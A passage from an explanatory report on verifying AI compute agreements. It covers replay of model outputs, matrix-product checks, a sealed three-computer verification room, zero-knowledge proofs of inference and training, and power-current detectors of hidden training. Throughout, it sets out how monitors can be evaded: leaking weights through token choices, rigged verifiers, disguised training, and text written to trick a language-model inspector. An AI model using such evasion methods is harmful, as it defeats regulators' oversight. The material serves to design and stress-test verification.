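4. A checker, called the warden, compares the answer with the seed and either flags it or lets it through.
5. The decoder reads the answer and tries to recover the string. The attacker wins only if every bit is right and the warden has not flagged the answer.

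The warden is secure at level (α, ε) if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and no attacker beats a random guess by more than ε. In the version that is harder for the defender, the decoder also knows the seed.

The warden's test estimates how likely an honest server with the same seed would have been to produce each token, allowing for rounding noise, and flags tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold. If *m* tokens would pass at some position, the choice among them can convey at most log₂ *m* bits, which is zero when only one token passes. The sum of these limits over all positions is the most information the whole message can contain, whatever encoding is used.

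In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, about 2% of token positions left a real choice, which they model as a choice between two tokens. A 500-token answer could then hide about 10 bits, whereas a free choice of every token could hide more than 8,000. The 10-bit figure assumes that the decoder does not know the seed and that the encoder has little time to search for an answer that carries its message. The laboratory could limit that time by requiring a minimum output speed. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might also find prompts that leave a choice at more positions.

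The main experimental result does not rely on these assumptions. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score, so the team added a second check on whether a token was among the model's highest-scoring choices. Together, the checks reduced the information that could escape to less than 0.5%, slowing any leak at least 200-fold. The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻², or 1%, but its introduction gives 10⁻²%, or one in 10,000. A laboratory that examined a billion tokens would get 10 million false alarms at the first rate and 100,000 at the second.

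Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days rather than about one day. Their example has roughly a terabyte of traffic a day, and larger data centres send far more. In the 200,000-GPU data centre considered earlier, an attacker limited to 0.5% of the data they could send by choosing tokens freely could still send about 26 million bits per second, enough to steal a model of that size in under four days.

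The bound also depends on a trusted log, a trusted verification server, an unpredictable choice of samples, and there being no other way for data to leave the building. A laboratory can arrange these conditions for itself, but a regulator would need taps and physical checks to establish them. A company that could choose the seed freely could try many seeds and keep the answer it liked. The coin-flip protocol described earlier could prevent this by supplying seeds that neither side controls. If the approved model reveals secrets as part of its normal behaviour, replay will still confirm the output as genuine.

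Exact replay is stricter because it accepts only one token at each position once the input, seed and setup are fixed. But it checks only the answers the verifier samples, and it may catch a thief too late to stop one who accepts being found out.

### Cheaper checks of one operation

Replay repeats every calculation in the chosen sample. But most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and the verifier can check the result of a matrix multiplication with far less work than recomputing it, using a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

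Suppose the company claims that *C* = *AB*, where all three are tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. The verifier picks a random list *r* of *n* zeros and ones, computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and separately computes *Cr*. It accepts the claim if

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

A correct *C* always passes, but whether an incorrect one passes depends on *r*. Take the faulty multiplier from the section on attestation. Let *A* have the rows (3, 5) and (1, 2), and let *B* have the rows (7, 1) and (2, 4). The correct product has the rows (31, 23) and (11, 9), but the faulty chip returns 29 instead of 31. With *r* = (1, 1), the verifier gets *A*(*Br*) = (54, 20) and *Cr* = (52, 20), so it finds the error. With *r* = (0, 1), both sides are (23, 9), so it misses the error.

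A wrong product passes one test with probability at most 1/2. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*, and suppose that *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is then *d* *rⱼ* plus a sum that does not involve *rⱼ*. With the rest of *r* fixed, changing *rⱼ* from 0 to 1 changes this entry by *d*, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. Both values are equally likely, which gives the bound. The probability that a wrong product passes *k* independent tests is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for *k* = 20.

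With *n* = 8,192, computing *AB* the ordinary way takes 8,192³, or about 550 billion, multiplications. One test multiplies a table by a list three times. Each time takes 8,192² multiplications, for a total of about 201 million. One test is therefore 3/*n*, or about 1/2,700, of the original work, and twenty tests are about 1/137 of it.

**Rounding.** This guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. An honest accelerator rounds its results, so *C* almost never equals *AB* exactly and the verifier has to accept small differences. Suppose each entry of *C* has an independent rounding error of typical size *e*. About half of the 8,192 entries in *r* are ones, so each entry of *Cr* adds up about 4,096 errors. These partly cancel, leaving a total of about √4,096, or 64, times *e*. Some of the 8,192 totals will be about four times larger than usual, so the verifier would need a tolerance of roughly 300*e*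 to avoid false alarms.

A single wrong entry that is off by 100*e* would then pass. A company that used a less precise number format throughout would be easier to catch, because every entry would have a larger error and the totals would exceed the tolerance. The test therefore works best against large errors and widespread changes. It loses no sensitivity for models that use 8-bit integers, because accelerators can add the products of such integers without rounding.

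The verifier also needs *A*, *B* and *C*. At two bytes per number, these tables take up about 400 MB for a single multiplication, so storing them for every step would be impractical. The company could regenerate them for the sampled steps, but the verifier would then need a hash or fingerprint from the original run to check that the tables match.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) checks individual values instead. The company commits to every activation in the calculation. The verifier picks one value in the output and recomputes it from the activations and weights that feed into it. The verifier then picks one of those activations at random, recomputes it the same way, and continues back to the input. The team first tried checking isolated values, but two models often differed only in their later layers,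 so many of the checks found no difference.

In tests that included Llama-2-7B, following whole paths detected every case where a model with very different behaviour had been substituted. The company's extra work took milliseconds, whereas a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. The method gives no comparable assurance against small changes. It also reveals some activations and weights to the verifier, so rival states would have to run it inside the isolated facility.

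### Finding the first difference between two runs

If two computers disagree about a long calculation, a referee can find out which is right without repeating all of it. Suppose both ran 100,000 training steps from the same starting point, and each committed to a hash of its state after every step. The referee compares the two hashes at step 50,000. If they match, the first difference comes later, and if not, it comes at or before that step. Repeatedly halving the range finds the first differing step after about 17 comparisons. The referee then repeats only that step, or searches within it for the first differing operation.

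Anchuri and colleagues include a protocol of this kind for checking a model's answers. *Verde* (2025), by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, applies the idea to machine-learning programs, including training. The search works only if honest computers agree in every bit, because otherwise the first difference would usually be harmless rounding. The team therefore wrote a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of floating-point operations. Cankaya notes that RepOps produced identical results for language models on several types of Nvidia GPU, using 32-bit arithmetic. Frontier companies mostly use faster, less precise formats, so they would have to change how they work before a verifier could apply the method to their normal jobs.

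The method also works only if at least one of the two computers gives correct answers. Arun and colleagues warn that commercial providers might collude, or might make the same mistake because they rent machines in the same data centre. Rival states have little reason to collude. In Cankaya's isolated facility, this kind of search could narrow a disagreement between the two sides' computers to one small calculation. Even a slow machine could repeat that calculation, or experts from both sides could work through it together.

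### What a mismatch means

A failed replay shows that the record does not match the declared computation, but not why. The company may have recorded the wrong batch size or software version, the software may have a bug, a chip may have made an error, or the company may have cheated.

Software faults can be large and last for weeks. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went undetected for weeks. In tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, some companies' versions matched the reference version's use of software tools only 61–72% of the time. A strict verifier would have flagged all of these cases, although none is evidence of intent to deceive.

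Hardware can also produce a wrong number without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Most public figures on how often this happens come from training. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 attributed 6 of the 419 interruptions mentioned earlier to such errors, or about one per 147,000 GPU-days. At that rate, the company with 5,000 accelerators would have about one a month. In its 2023 report on the Gemini models, Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Meta's figure is probably too low, because it counts only errors that interrupted the job and that engineers identified.

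One isolated error a month would almost never turn up in a random sample of answers. If a chip kept making errors and made every answer from its eight-GPU server wrong, 0.16% of the company's work would be wrong, and 300 random checks would have about a 38% chance of finding at least one bad answer.

Cankaya wants the two sides to test the whole system before an agreement starts, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. Nobody has published a detailed procedure for investigating mismatches, but the methods in this section suggest how the causes might be told apart:

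| Cause | Likely pattern | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong metadata | The mismatch disappears with a different batch size, software version or chip type | Replay with plausible alternatives |
| Software fault | Many records from the same software version, on many machines | Replay with the exact version in use at the time |
| Lasting hardware fault | Records from one accelerator or server | Repeat the work on that accelerator and on another of the same type |
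| One-off hardware error | A single record that nobody can reproduce | Compare the number of such records with the expected error rate |
| Cheating | Could resemble any of these | Check whether the company's explanation also fits its other records |

The investigators should first repeat the replay on a second computer, in case the verifier's own equipment made the error. Exact replay can then help them work out what the company ran, because rounding differences depend on details such as batch size. If a record fails with the declared batch size of 16 but matches in every bit with 17, the company probably ran one more request than it declared. The omission might be a clerical error, but the company should be able to produce the missing request.

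A one-off hardware error can't be reproduced, so a cheating company could blame one for any single mismatch, but not for repeated mismatches. Suppose testing had shown that hardware errors spoil one honest answer in 100,000, and the verifier checks 3,000 answers a month. Two or more unexplained mismatches in the same month would then happen by chance only about once in 2,300 months. A company could still cheat so rarely that its false records were no more common than hardware errors, so replay will miss more fraud on less reliable hardware.

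## Checking confidential records without disclosing them

Replaying a recorded answer requires the model's weights, the user's request and often the company's own code, none of which the company will show to the regulator. If the replay runs on the company's machine, the regulator has little reason to believe the result. If it runs on the regulator's machine, the company has to give its secrets to a computer it does not control or monitor. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar conflict with their information barriers.

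Cankaya considers two ways to check the records without disclosing them. In the first, the company's and the regulator's computers read the records inside a sealed room, and both parties control what comes out. In the second, the company keeps its records and gives the regulator a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the records is true and reveals nothing more. Cankaya prefers the sealed room for now because the proofs still require a lot of computation.

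### A room with three computers

The room is the isolated facility described earlier, which Cankaya calls an evaluation environment. It stands inside the company's data centre, so confidential records never leave the building, and it may need only three server racks. It holds three computers that come from different supply chains and run different software. The company trusts one, the regulator trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. When the regulator challenges some hashes, the company enters the matching records, and glass splitters give each computer an identical copy. Each computer checks the hashes, replays the work, and checks the records against the agreement's rules, for example that the model must be on the approved list. If all three computers reach the same result, that result leaves the room and both sides receive a copy.

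If nothing is wrong, the result can contain only the challenged hashes, which the regulator already has. Otherwise, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious records. This fixed format leaves almost no room for a hidden message.

The company needs much tighter protection around the regulator's computer than around its own servers, because the regulator's computer handles weights and customers' data. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A small room is easier to guard than a whole data centre, but putting one in every data centre creates many places where a leak could occur. Data centres could share one room, but confidential data would then have to travel to it. Cankaya leaves this choice open, along with how to install the computers and supply them with power securely.

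### If one or two computers are rigged

Suppose a sampled answer came from an unapproved model, and the company has rigged its computer in the room to report a match. The other two computers report a mismatch, so no result leaves the room and the two sides investigate. The company does not get a clean result, but it has blocked the finding against it. The investigation matters as much as the comparison, because without it a company could block every unwelcome result.

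The release rule determines what happens if two of the parties collude, though Cankaya does not analyze this case. The table compares the release rule with a simple majority vote.

| Rigged computers | Aim | All three must agree | Two of three are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's | Pass a false record | No result leaves | The mismatch comes out |
| Company's and third party's | Pass a false record | No result leaves | The false record passes |
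| Regulator's | Put a secret in the result | No result leaves | Only the honest result leaves |
| Regulator's and third party's | Put a secret in the result | No result leaves | The secret leaves |

Requiring all three computers to agree protects each side even if the other two parties collude. A majority vote would keep working if one computer failed, but both sides would then depend on the third party's honesty. Under Cankaya's rule, two computers would be enough to give each side a veto. The third makes it less likely that every computer has the same flaw, and it helps investigators find out which computer is at fault. For that, the halving search described earlier would be safer than counting votes, because two colluders could blame the honest computer.

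Like the monitoring devices, a computer in the room can leak a secret through deliberate faults. If the regulator's computer disagreed on one check in every 10,000, the position of that check would convey about 13 bits, and 20 such faults would be enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

Releasing one result for each batch of 10,000 checks would reduce the leak to about one bit per batch, as long as investigating a failed batch did not reveal which check had failed. The limit on faults should also apply to the combined total from the regulator's and third party's computers. Otherwise, each could leak part of a key.

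### Flaws that all three share

Comparing the results of several computers exposes an error only if they don't all make the same one. Suppose each of three computers has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three have one is one in a million. If the 1% risk comes from a software library that all three run, the chance is still 1%.

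Cankaya therefore wants the three computers to share as few components and as little code as possible. This is difficult because all three have to reproduce the rounding of the company's accelerators. If they used the same emulator, they would share its bugs, so ideally each party would write its own. SAFER PATH, an earlier research system that Cankaya cites, runs programs across several untrusted processors and relies on the processors being different. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip, so it did not test this assumption.

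Cankaya suggests using language models as inspectors to judge whether an answer served a forbidden purpose, and cites a protocol, Agentic Witnessing, in which the inspector can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each reply reveals at most two bits. This check is also vulnerable, because a record could contain text written to trick the inspector into approving it. If all three computers run the same model, the trick may work on all of them.

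### A small controller for a fast accelerator

Each party needs a computer that is powerful enough to run a large model and simple enough to secure against attack, but a single machine is unlikely to be both. Cankaya divides the work between a small controller that its owner can secure and an ordinary accelerator that nobody has to trust. The controller checks that both sides have signed the replay program. It then sends the accelerator the declared inputs, but not the output the company claims, and compares the accelerator's output with the claimed one.

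In the faulty multiplier example, the company's record gives 29 as the product of the row (3, 5) and the column (7, 2). The regulator's controller sends the accelerator only the row and the column, and a working accelerator returns 31. A rigged accelerator could hide the mismatch only by returning 29, which it has not received. It would have almost no chance of matching thousands of activations by guessing.

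This precaution fails in three situations:

- **The same fault.** If the replay accelerator has the same faulty multiplier, it also returns 29. In Cankaya's earlier design, the untrusted replay device is identical to the company's own system. This makes the rounding easy to reproduce, but it also reproduces any fault common to that type of chip.
- **A rule agreed in advance.** Trojans in both accelerators could change a result in the same way whenever a certain input appears, so neither would need to see the claim. Substituting a whole model like this would be harder, because the Trojan would need that model's weights.
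- **An output hidden in the input.** The quick replay method feeds the whole recorded answer to the accelerator. A rigged accelerator could then return scores that favour the recorded tokens. The controller would have to compare something the tokens do not give away, such as recorded activations, or have the accelerator generate one token at a time.

There is some precedent for such a controller. Cankaya describes TrustGuard, in which a small chip called a sentry rechecks an untrusted processor's arithmetic before letting any output leave. The prototype sentry has 3,543 lines of hardware code, which may be short enough to verify mathematically. But TrustGuard has a single sentry that everyone trusts, whereas each party in Cankaya's room needs its own sentry.

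### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, no computer belonging to the regulator ever handles the secrets. The company proves that it knows some private data *w* for which a public calculation *C* turns an input *x* into an output *y*:

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*.

For inference, *w* contains the weights and all the intermediate values. The company first commits to the weights, then proves that a model with those weights turns the request into the answer. For training, it commits to the data and weights and proves that it computed the forward pass, the backward pass and the update correctly at each step.

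The commitments are public, and the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, usually is too, because it determines the equations in the proof. Cankaya notes that researchers have also hidden the architecture, but only for convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images. In the regulator's case, the request and answer would also have to stay private, so the company would have to prove that they match the hashes from the network tap.

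*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the methods and the resources they need. Most systems that can handle large language models use the sumcheck protocol, which checks a long sum without adding up all its terms. Suppose the company has committed to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and claims that they add up to 10. The formula *g*(*a*, *b*) = 1 + 2*a* + *b* gives these four numbers when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1.

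1. The company adds the cases *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 and sends the result, 3 + 4*a*. The regulator checks that *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 give 3 + 7 = 10.
2. The regulator picks a random *a*, say 5, which gives 23. The company sends *g*(5, *b*) = 11 + *b*, and the regulator checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
3. The regulator picks a random *b*, say 3, which gives 14. The company proves from its commitment that *g*(5, 3) is indeed 14.

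To claim a total of 11, the company would need a false formula in the first step, such as 4 + 3*a*, which matches the true formula only at *a* = 1. For any other *a*, the company has to defend another false sum, and it will almost certainly fail at the last step. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The formulas reveal something about the numbers, so a zero-knowledge version has to hide the formulas too.

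Some functions in a model, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as sums and products. For these, the company commits to a table of all valid input–output pairs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

### What proofs cost

The regulator can often check a proof within seconds, but the company needs far longer to produce one because the proof has to cover every intermediate value, using arithmetic that AI chips handle poorly. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The job fits on an 80 GB card only because the software works through one layer at a time.

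zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, was an early system for models of this size. It took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one GPU could make about 108 such proofs. The table does the same calculation for other figures in the review.

| Work proved | Parameters | Time per proof | Proofs per GPU per day |
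|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, zkLLM's published figure | 13 billion | 803 s | 108 |
| Forward pass, estimated from Xia and colleagues' test of one layer | 7 billion | about 1,530 s | 56 |
| Forward pass, from a vendor's claim of 53 tokens per second | 31 billion | about 39 s | about 2,200 |
| Fine-tuning step, VeriLoRA's published figures | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s | 347–708 |
| Fine-tuning step, measured by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | 327 s | 264 |

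The forward passes cover 2,048 tokens each, but the tests used different hardware and settings. The vendor's claimed result would be a large improvement, but it comes from a company blog post without peer review. The fine-tuning steps are a relatively easy case because they train only a small addition to a fixed model. Even so, proving one takes about a thousand times as long as running it, according to the published figures. Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 times for a model with 7 billion parameters.

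This may be practical if the company proves only a sample of its work. If 108 proofs in a day all succeed, the sampling formula gives 95% confidence that at most 2.7% of the records are false. If the company with 5,000 accelerators used ten of them for proofs, that limit would fall to about 0.28%.

Frontier models are much larger. Cankaya extrapolates from zkLLM that a model 100 times larger would take only ten times as long to prove, which would allow about 11 proofs per GPU per day. This may be optimistic, since Xia and colleagues describe the work of proving a matrix multiplication as linear in the size of the matrix. If the total work grew in proportion to the size of the model, one GPU would produce about one proof a day, even if it had enough memory.

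The proof software also needs careful checking. Xia and colleagues found that, in a reworked version of zkLLM's public code, a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. The mathematics was sound, but the code did not tie the weights to the claim being proved.

### Integers and floating-point numbers

These proofs need exact arithmetic, but accelerators use floating-point numbers and round them. Most proof systems therefore convert the model's numbers to integers and calculate with remainders after division by a large prime.

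The conversion barely affects the model's quality. Cankaya cites a test in which perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 6.520 to 6.528. But the integer version can still choose a different token, so its proof might not match the answer recorded by the tap. For inference, the company could instead prove that each recorded token scored close enough to the integer version's top choice. In training, the differences carry over from step to step, so the two versions end up with different weights.

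*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes proving the floating-point calculation itself. The proof represents each number by integers for its sign, exponent and digits, and includes equations for the rounding rules. In the earlier rounding example, it would confirm that 257 becomes 256. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

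The design keeps costs down by leaving most of the calculation outside the proof:

1. Before training, the company commits to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the accelerators hash six arrays in each layer at every step.
3. The regulator later picks a step and random entries in its arrays. The company repeats the step from stored weights to recover the values.
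4. The company proves that these values match the earlier hashes and that the chosen entries follow from their inputs, including the rounding.

The regulator samples 4,605 entries from a typical matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step of Llama 3.1 405B this way would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. For a $100 million training run with 100,000 steps, they suggest proving ten full steps and running thousands of smaller checks, which would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget. If 1% of the steps were false, the ten full proofs would have about a 10% chance of including one. The smaller checks would reach many more steps, but might miss the false operation within a step.

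Their security analysis instead assumes 1,000 sampled steps, which would miss such cheating about once in 23,000 times. Proving all 1,000 in full would cost about $14 million, so the strong guarantee is not available at the low price. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a regulator who only wants to know whether a run exceeded a computing limit would need far fewer proofs.

The company also has to make its training exactly repeatable. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. The other overheads are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, but nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. They call this the riskiest part of the plan. The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

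### Tying a proof to the real cluster

A valid proof shows that certain numbers follow from others, but not which machines produced them. The company could commit to a consistent training run that its declared cluster never performed, and use the cluster for something else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call such runs phantom computations. Extra sampling would not expose one, because every equation would hold.

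They therefore tie the proof to traffic between the cluster's servers. Suppose one server calculates the first half of a model and sends the results to another. The company commits to those results, and a tap owned by the regulator separately hashes the traffic. The proof must then show that a sampled value appears both in the company's commitment and at the right place in the recorded traffic. For inference, the tap at the edge of the data centre can similarly link the proof to the recorded request and answer.

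Matching the two records is an unsolved engineering problem. Nvidia's communication library has no fixed public format for arranging arrays in network traffic, and the arrangement changes with the library's settings. The taps also miss traffic between accelerators in the same server. A company with enough hidden chips could calculate the values elsewhere and send them through the monitored links, although it would need a second cluster to do the declared work.

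Even a proof tied to real traffic may overstate how much computing took place. Xia and colleagues point out that a company can choose a large model's weights so that a much smaller model gives the same outputs, and the proof will still pass. The company could then do less work than it declared and use the spare accelerator time for something else.

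## Power and current measurements as evidence

A company that trains an undeclared model in spare accelerator time still has to power the chips. A verifier can clamp a sensor around the supply cable and measure the current without reading the company's data or relying on the chips' own reports. It is much harder to work out from these measurements what the chips computed.

### Why energy is a loose measure of work

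A circuit uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1, so a chip that does more arithmetic generally draws more power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the relation as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀.

Here *P* is the measured power, *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is the overhead, the power the card draws for everything except computing. Energy per operation is usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A meter can't distinguish a chip that does 100 trillion operations a second at 2 pJ each from one that does 200 trillion at 1 pJ each, because both use 200 watts for arithmetic.

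The company controls most of what determines *r*. Kimpson and colleagues measured its effects on Nvidia A100s by multiplying matrices of the same size in different ways.

| What the company can change | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | 13.5-fold |
| Data values | 1.9-fold |
| Whether the data stay in the chip's cache or come from its main memory | 1.04-fold |
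| Supply voltage, which rises with clock speed | about 1.5-fold (assumed, not measured) |

Operations on longer numbers use more energy because they need more circuitry, and multiplying zeros uses less because it flips far fewer bits than multiplying ordinary data. Moving data from memory takes a lot of energy, but matrix multiplication uses each number many times, so memory traffic would probably have a larger effect in other kinds of work. Clock speed affects energy per operation only through voltage, because a faster chip also finishes more operations. Energy per operation rose 25-fold from the least energy-intensive combination to the most. The overhead also varied, from 63 watts on a cold card to 96 watts just after heavy work.

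### How much computation a meter can miss

In this threat model, the company controls the software, the data values, the number formats, the clock and the idle states. The regulator has a meter outside the chip and a declaration of how many operations the company ran. Kimpson and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. The regulator would have to establish the second assumption separately, for example by replay.

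A company can then cheat by running its declared work on data that take little energy. The regulator doesn't know this and has to allow for data that take more, so the company can use the difference for hidden work. It can save more energy by keeping the overhead low. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest hidden computation that the power trace cannot exclude, as a fraction of the machine's capacity. Capacity means the number of operations the machine could do in the same period at its published peak speed, in the declared number format. If the declared work uses a share *h* of this capacity, β is the smaller of two limits:

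- energy: [*h*(*r*_high − *r*_low) + Δ*P*₀/*F*_max] / *r*_hidden
- time: (1 − *h*)γ

The declared work uses between *r*_low and *r*_high of energy per operation, and the hidden work uses at least *r*_hidden. The uncertainty in the overhead is Δ*P*₀, the peak speed is *F*_max, and the hidden format runs γ times faster. More declared work makes the hidden work harder to detect but leaves less time for it. The bound β\* is the maximum of β over all *h*.

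Suppose the company declares 16-bit work on an A100 and hides 8-bit work, which runs twice as fast. The declared work uses 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, and the hidden work uses at least 0.51 pJ. The overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts, and the peak speed is 312 trillion operations a second. The energy and time limits on hidden work meet when the declared work uses 42% of the capacity. The energy limit is then (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. Over a day, the meter readings would be consistent with hidden operations equal to up to about 28 hours of declared-format work at full speed.

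This figure already assumes that the regulator has confirmed the declared number format. If the regulator also reruns the declared work on its own hardware with the same data, it learns how much energy that work should take. The gap then shrinks from 1.09 pJ to 0.05 pJ, the difference Kimpson and colleagues assume between the two sides' machines, and β\* falls to 0.34. About three-quarters of what remains comes from the uncertain overhead.

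β\* falls to 0.34 only if the regulator also knows the clock speed. Otherwise the company could run the declared work at a lower voltage than the regulator used, and β\* would stay at about 1. Signed clock readings, locked clocks, or an antenna that picks up the clock's radio emissions could solve this, but none is ready to deploy.

| What the regulator knows or assumes (cumulative) | β\* | Hidden work per day, in hours at full declared-format speed |
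|---|---|---|
| Power draw and declared number format | 1.16 | 28 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | about 1 | about 24 |
| Clock speed and where the data sit in memory | 0.34 | 8 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a measured piece of a language model | 0.071 | 1.7 |
| The card was never cold | 0.059 | 1.4 |

The 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying zeros, which is not useful work, so the fourth row gives a figure for one layer of a real language model. Run in 8-bit format, that layer used at least 2.53 pJ per operation. Kimpson and colleagues measured only two versions of the layer and do not claim that all useful work takes as much energy.

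β\* may overstate what a company can hide, because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all be at their cheapest together. To see how much a real cheat could hide, the team ran the same declared work on cheap data, added hidden 8-bit work, and kept the total energy within the range of an honest run on expensive data. This hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity, or almost ten hours of work a day. The true limit for this card therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and a meter that knows only the number format is a weak check on the amount of computation.

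The energy readings came from the A100's own counter, which the team trusted as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the power feed would also record power conversion losses and cooling energy, which would widen the bounds. Nobody has yet derived the equivalent bound for a cluster.

### Recognising training from its current

These bounds use only total energy, but how the current rises and falls can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. The clearest sign of training is a dip in current during the optimiser update, the step that changes the weights. The processor is less busy during this step because memory speed limits it.

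In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. However, the inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the generation of answers.

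Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98.2% on nine types of Nvidia GPU using the chips' own counters, such as those for power, temperature and memory use. This method needs no probe, but the regulator is again relying on the chip's own report, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that some hardware mechanism protects the counters from tampering. An external probe does not need this protection, but the regulator has to guard the probe.

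The probe needs no access to weights or requests, but its recordings could still reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover models' designs and weights, as well as users' text. A probe that samples more slowly would presumably reveal less, and their classifier was still about 95% accurate with 1/256 of the samples.

### Why accuracy on honest work is not enough

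Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. The hardest disguise to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a fixed model, and hid its short updates in a long stream of inference. A classifier trained only on ordinary recordings caught between 30% and 74% of these traces. Also training it on the other three disguises raised this to between 48% and 88%. Rahman and Tajdari's results on their most difficult disguised workloads were similar, at 43% to 87%.

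The 97% average comes from a test on honest work, where nobody designed the jobs to fool the detector. A cheating company can study the detector, try many disguises and keep using the best one. Its risk of being caught depends on that disguise, so we can infer little about that risk from the average.

Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for the brief dip during the optimiser update, which raised detection of disguised LoRA to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule for this disguise, so the result does not show how well it would work against a different one.

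*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports tests on new recordings of classifiers rebuilt from the original recipe. The classifier trained on ordinary work missed every current trace of a job in which training and inference shared the GPU without restriction. The one trained on disguised work caught this job, but it also labelled all honest prompt processing as training. The rebuilt classifiers were not exact copies and reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings.

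The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a detector that a company can evade slows hidden training.

### Comparing the current with the declaration

A detector can instead learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. The supply-current experiment tested this on one H200, with a small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of processing prompts, generating answers and idling. A probe sampled the current about 200,000 times a second, for 23.4 hours in total. The check worked as follows:

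1. The detector learned from recordings of declared work, with no examples of training.
2. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold, so that about 5% of their five-second windows scored as more unusual than the threshold.
3. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

The experiment disguised training by alternating it with inference, running both at once, varying the timing of the steps, padding them, or lowering the GPU's power limit. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for every disguise. On a separate test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, though an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. The disguises did not include the diluted LoRA that had defeated earlier classifiers.

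The detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the model was generating answers and 0.1% of idle windows. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The results are therefore compatible with up to six false alarms an hour during inference.

The company could also contaminate the recordings used to set up the detector. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of declared work in the recordings that set the threshold, about 5% of the total, made the detector miss every window of one disguised job without raising extra alarms. An honest mistake can have a similar effect. When idling was in the threshold recordings but missing from those the detector learned from, it missed all 188 episodes. A regulator would have to witness the recordings being made and occasionally run known training to check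 that the detector still responds.

An alarm means only that the work looks different from what was declared. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The regulator would need other evidence to find out what had run.

### From one card to a data centre

At one false alarm per card every 8.8 hours, the company with 5,000 accelerators would cause about 570 false alarms an hour. It would also have to provide recordings of every model and type of work it declares. The experiment did not test whether one probe can monitor several GPUs, or whether the detector works on training spread across many chips.

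A large training run might be easier to detect from one meter for the whole building than from a meter on a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that accelerators training one model compute together and then pause together to exchange gradients, about once a second. On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, the cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. In a cluster, the chips' power draw rises and falls in step, so the swing from 5,000 chips is 5,000 times that of one. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so they would grow only about 71-fold, the square root of 5,000.

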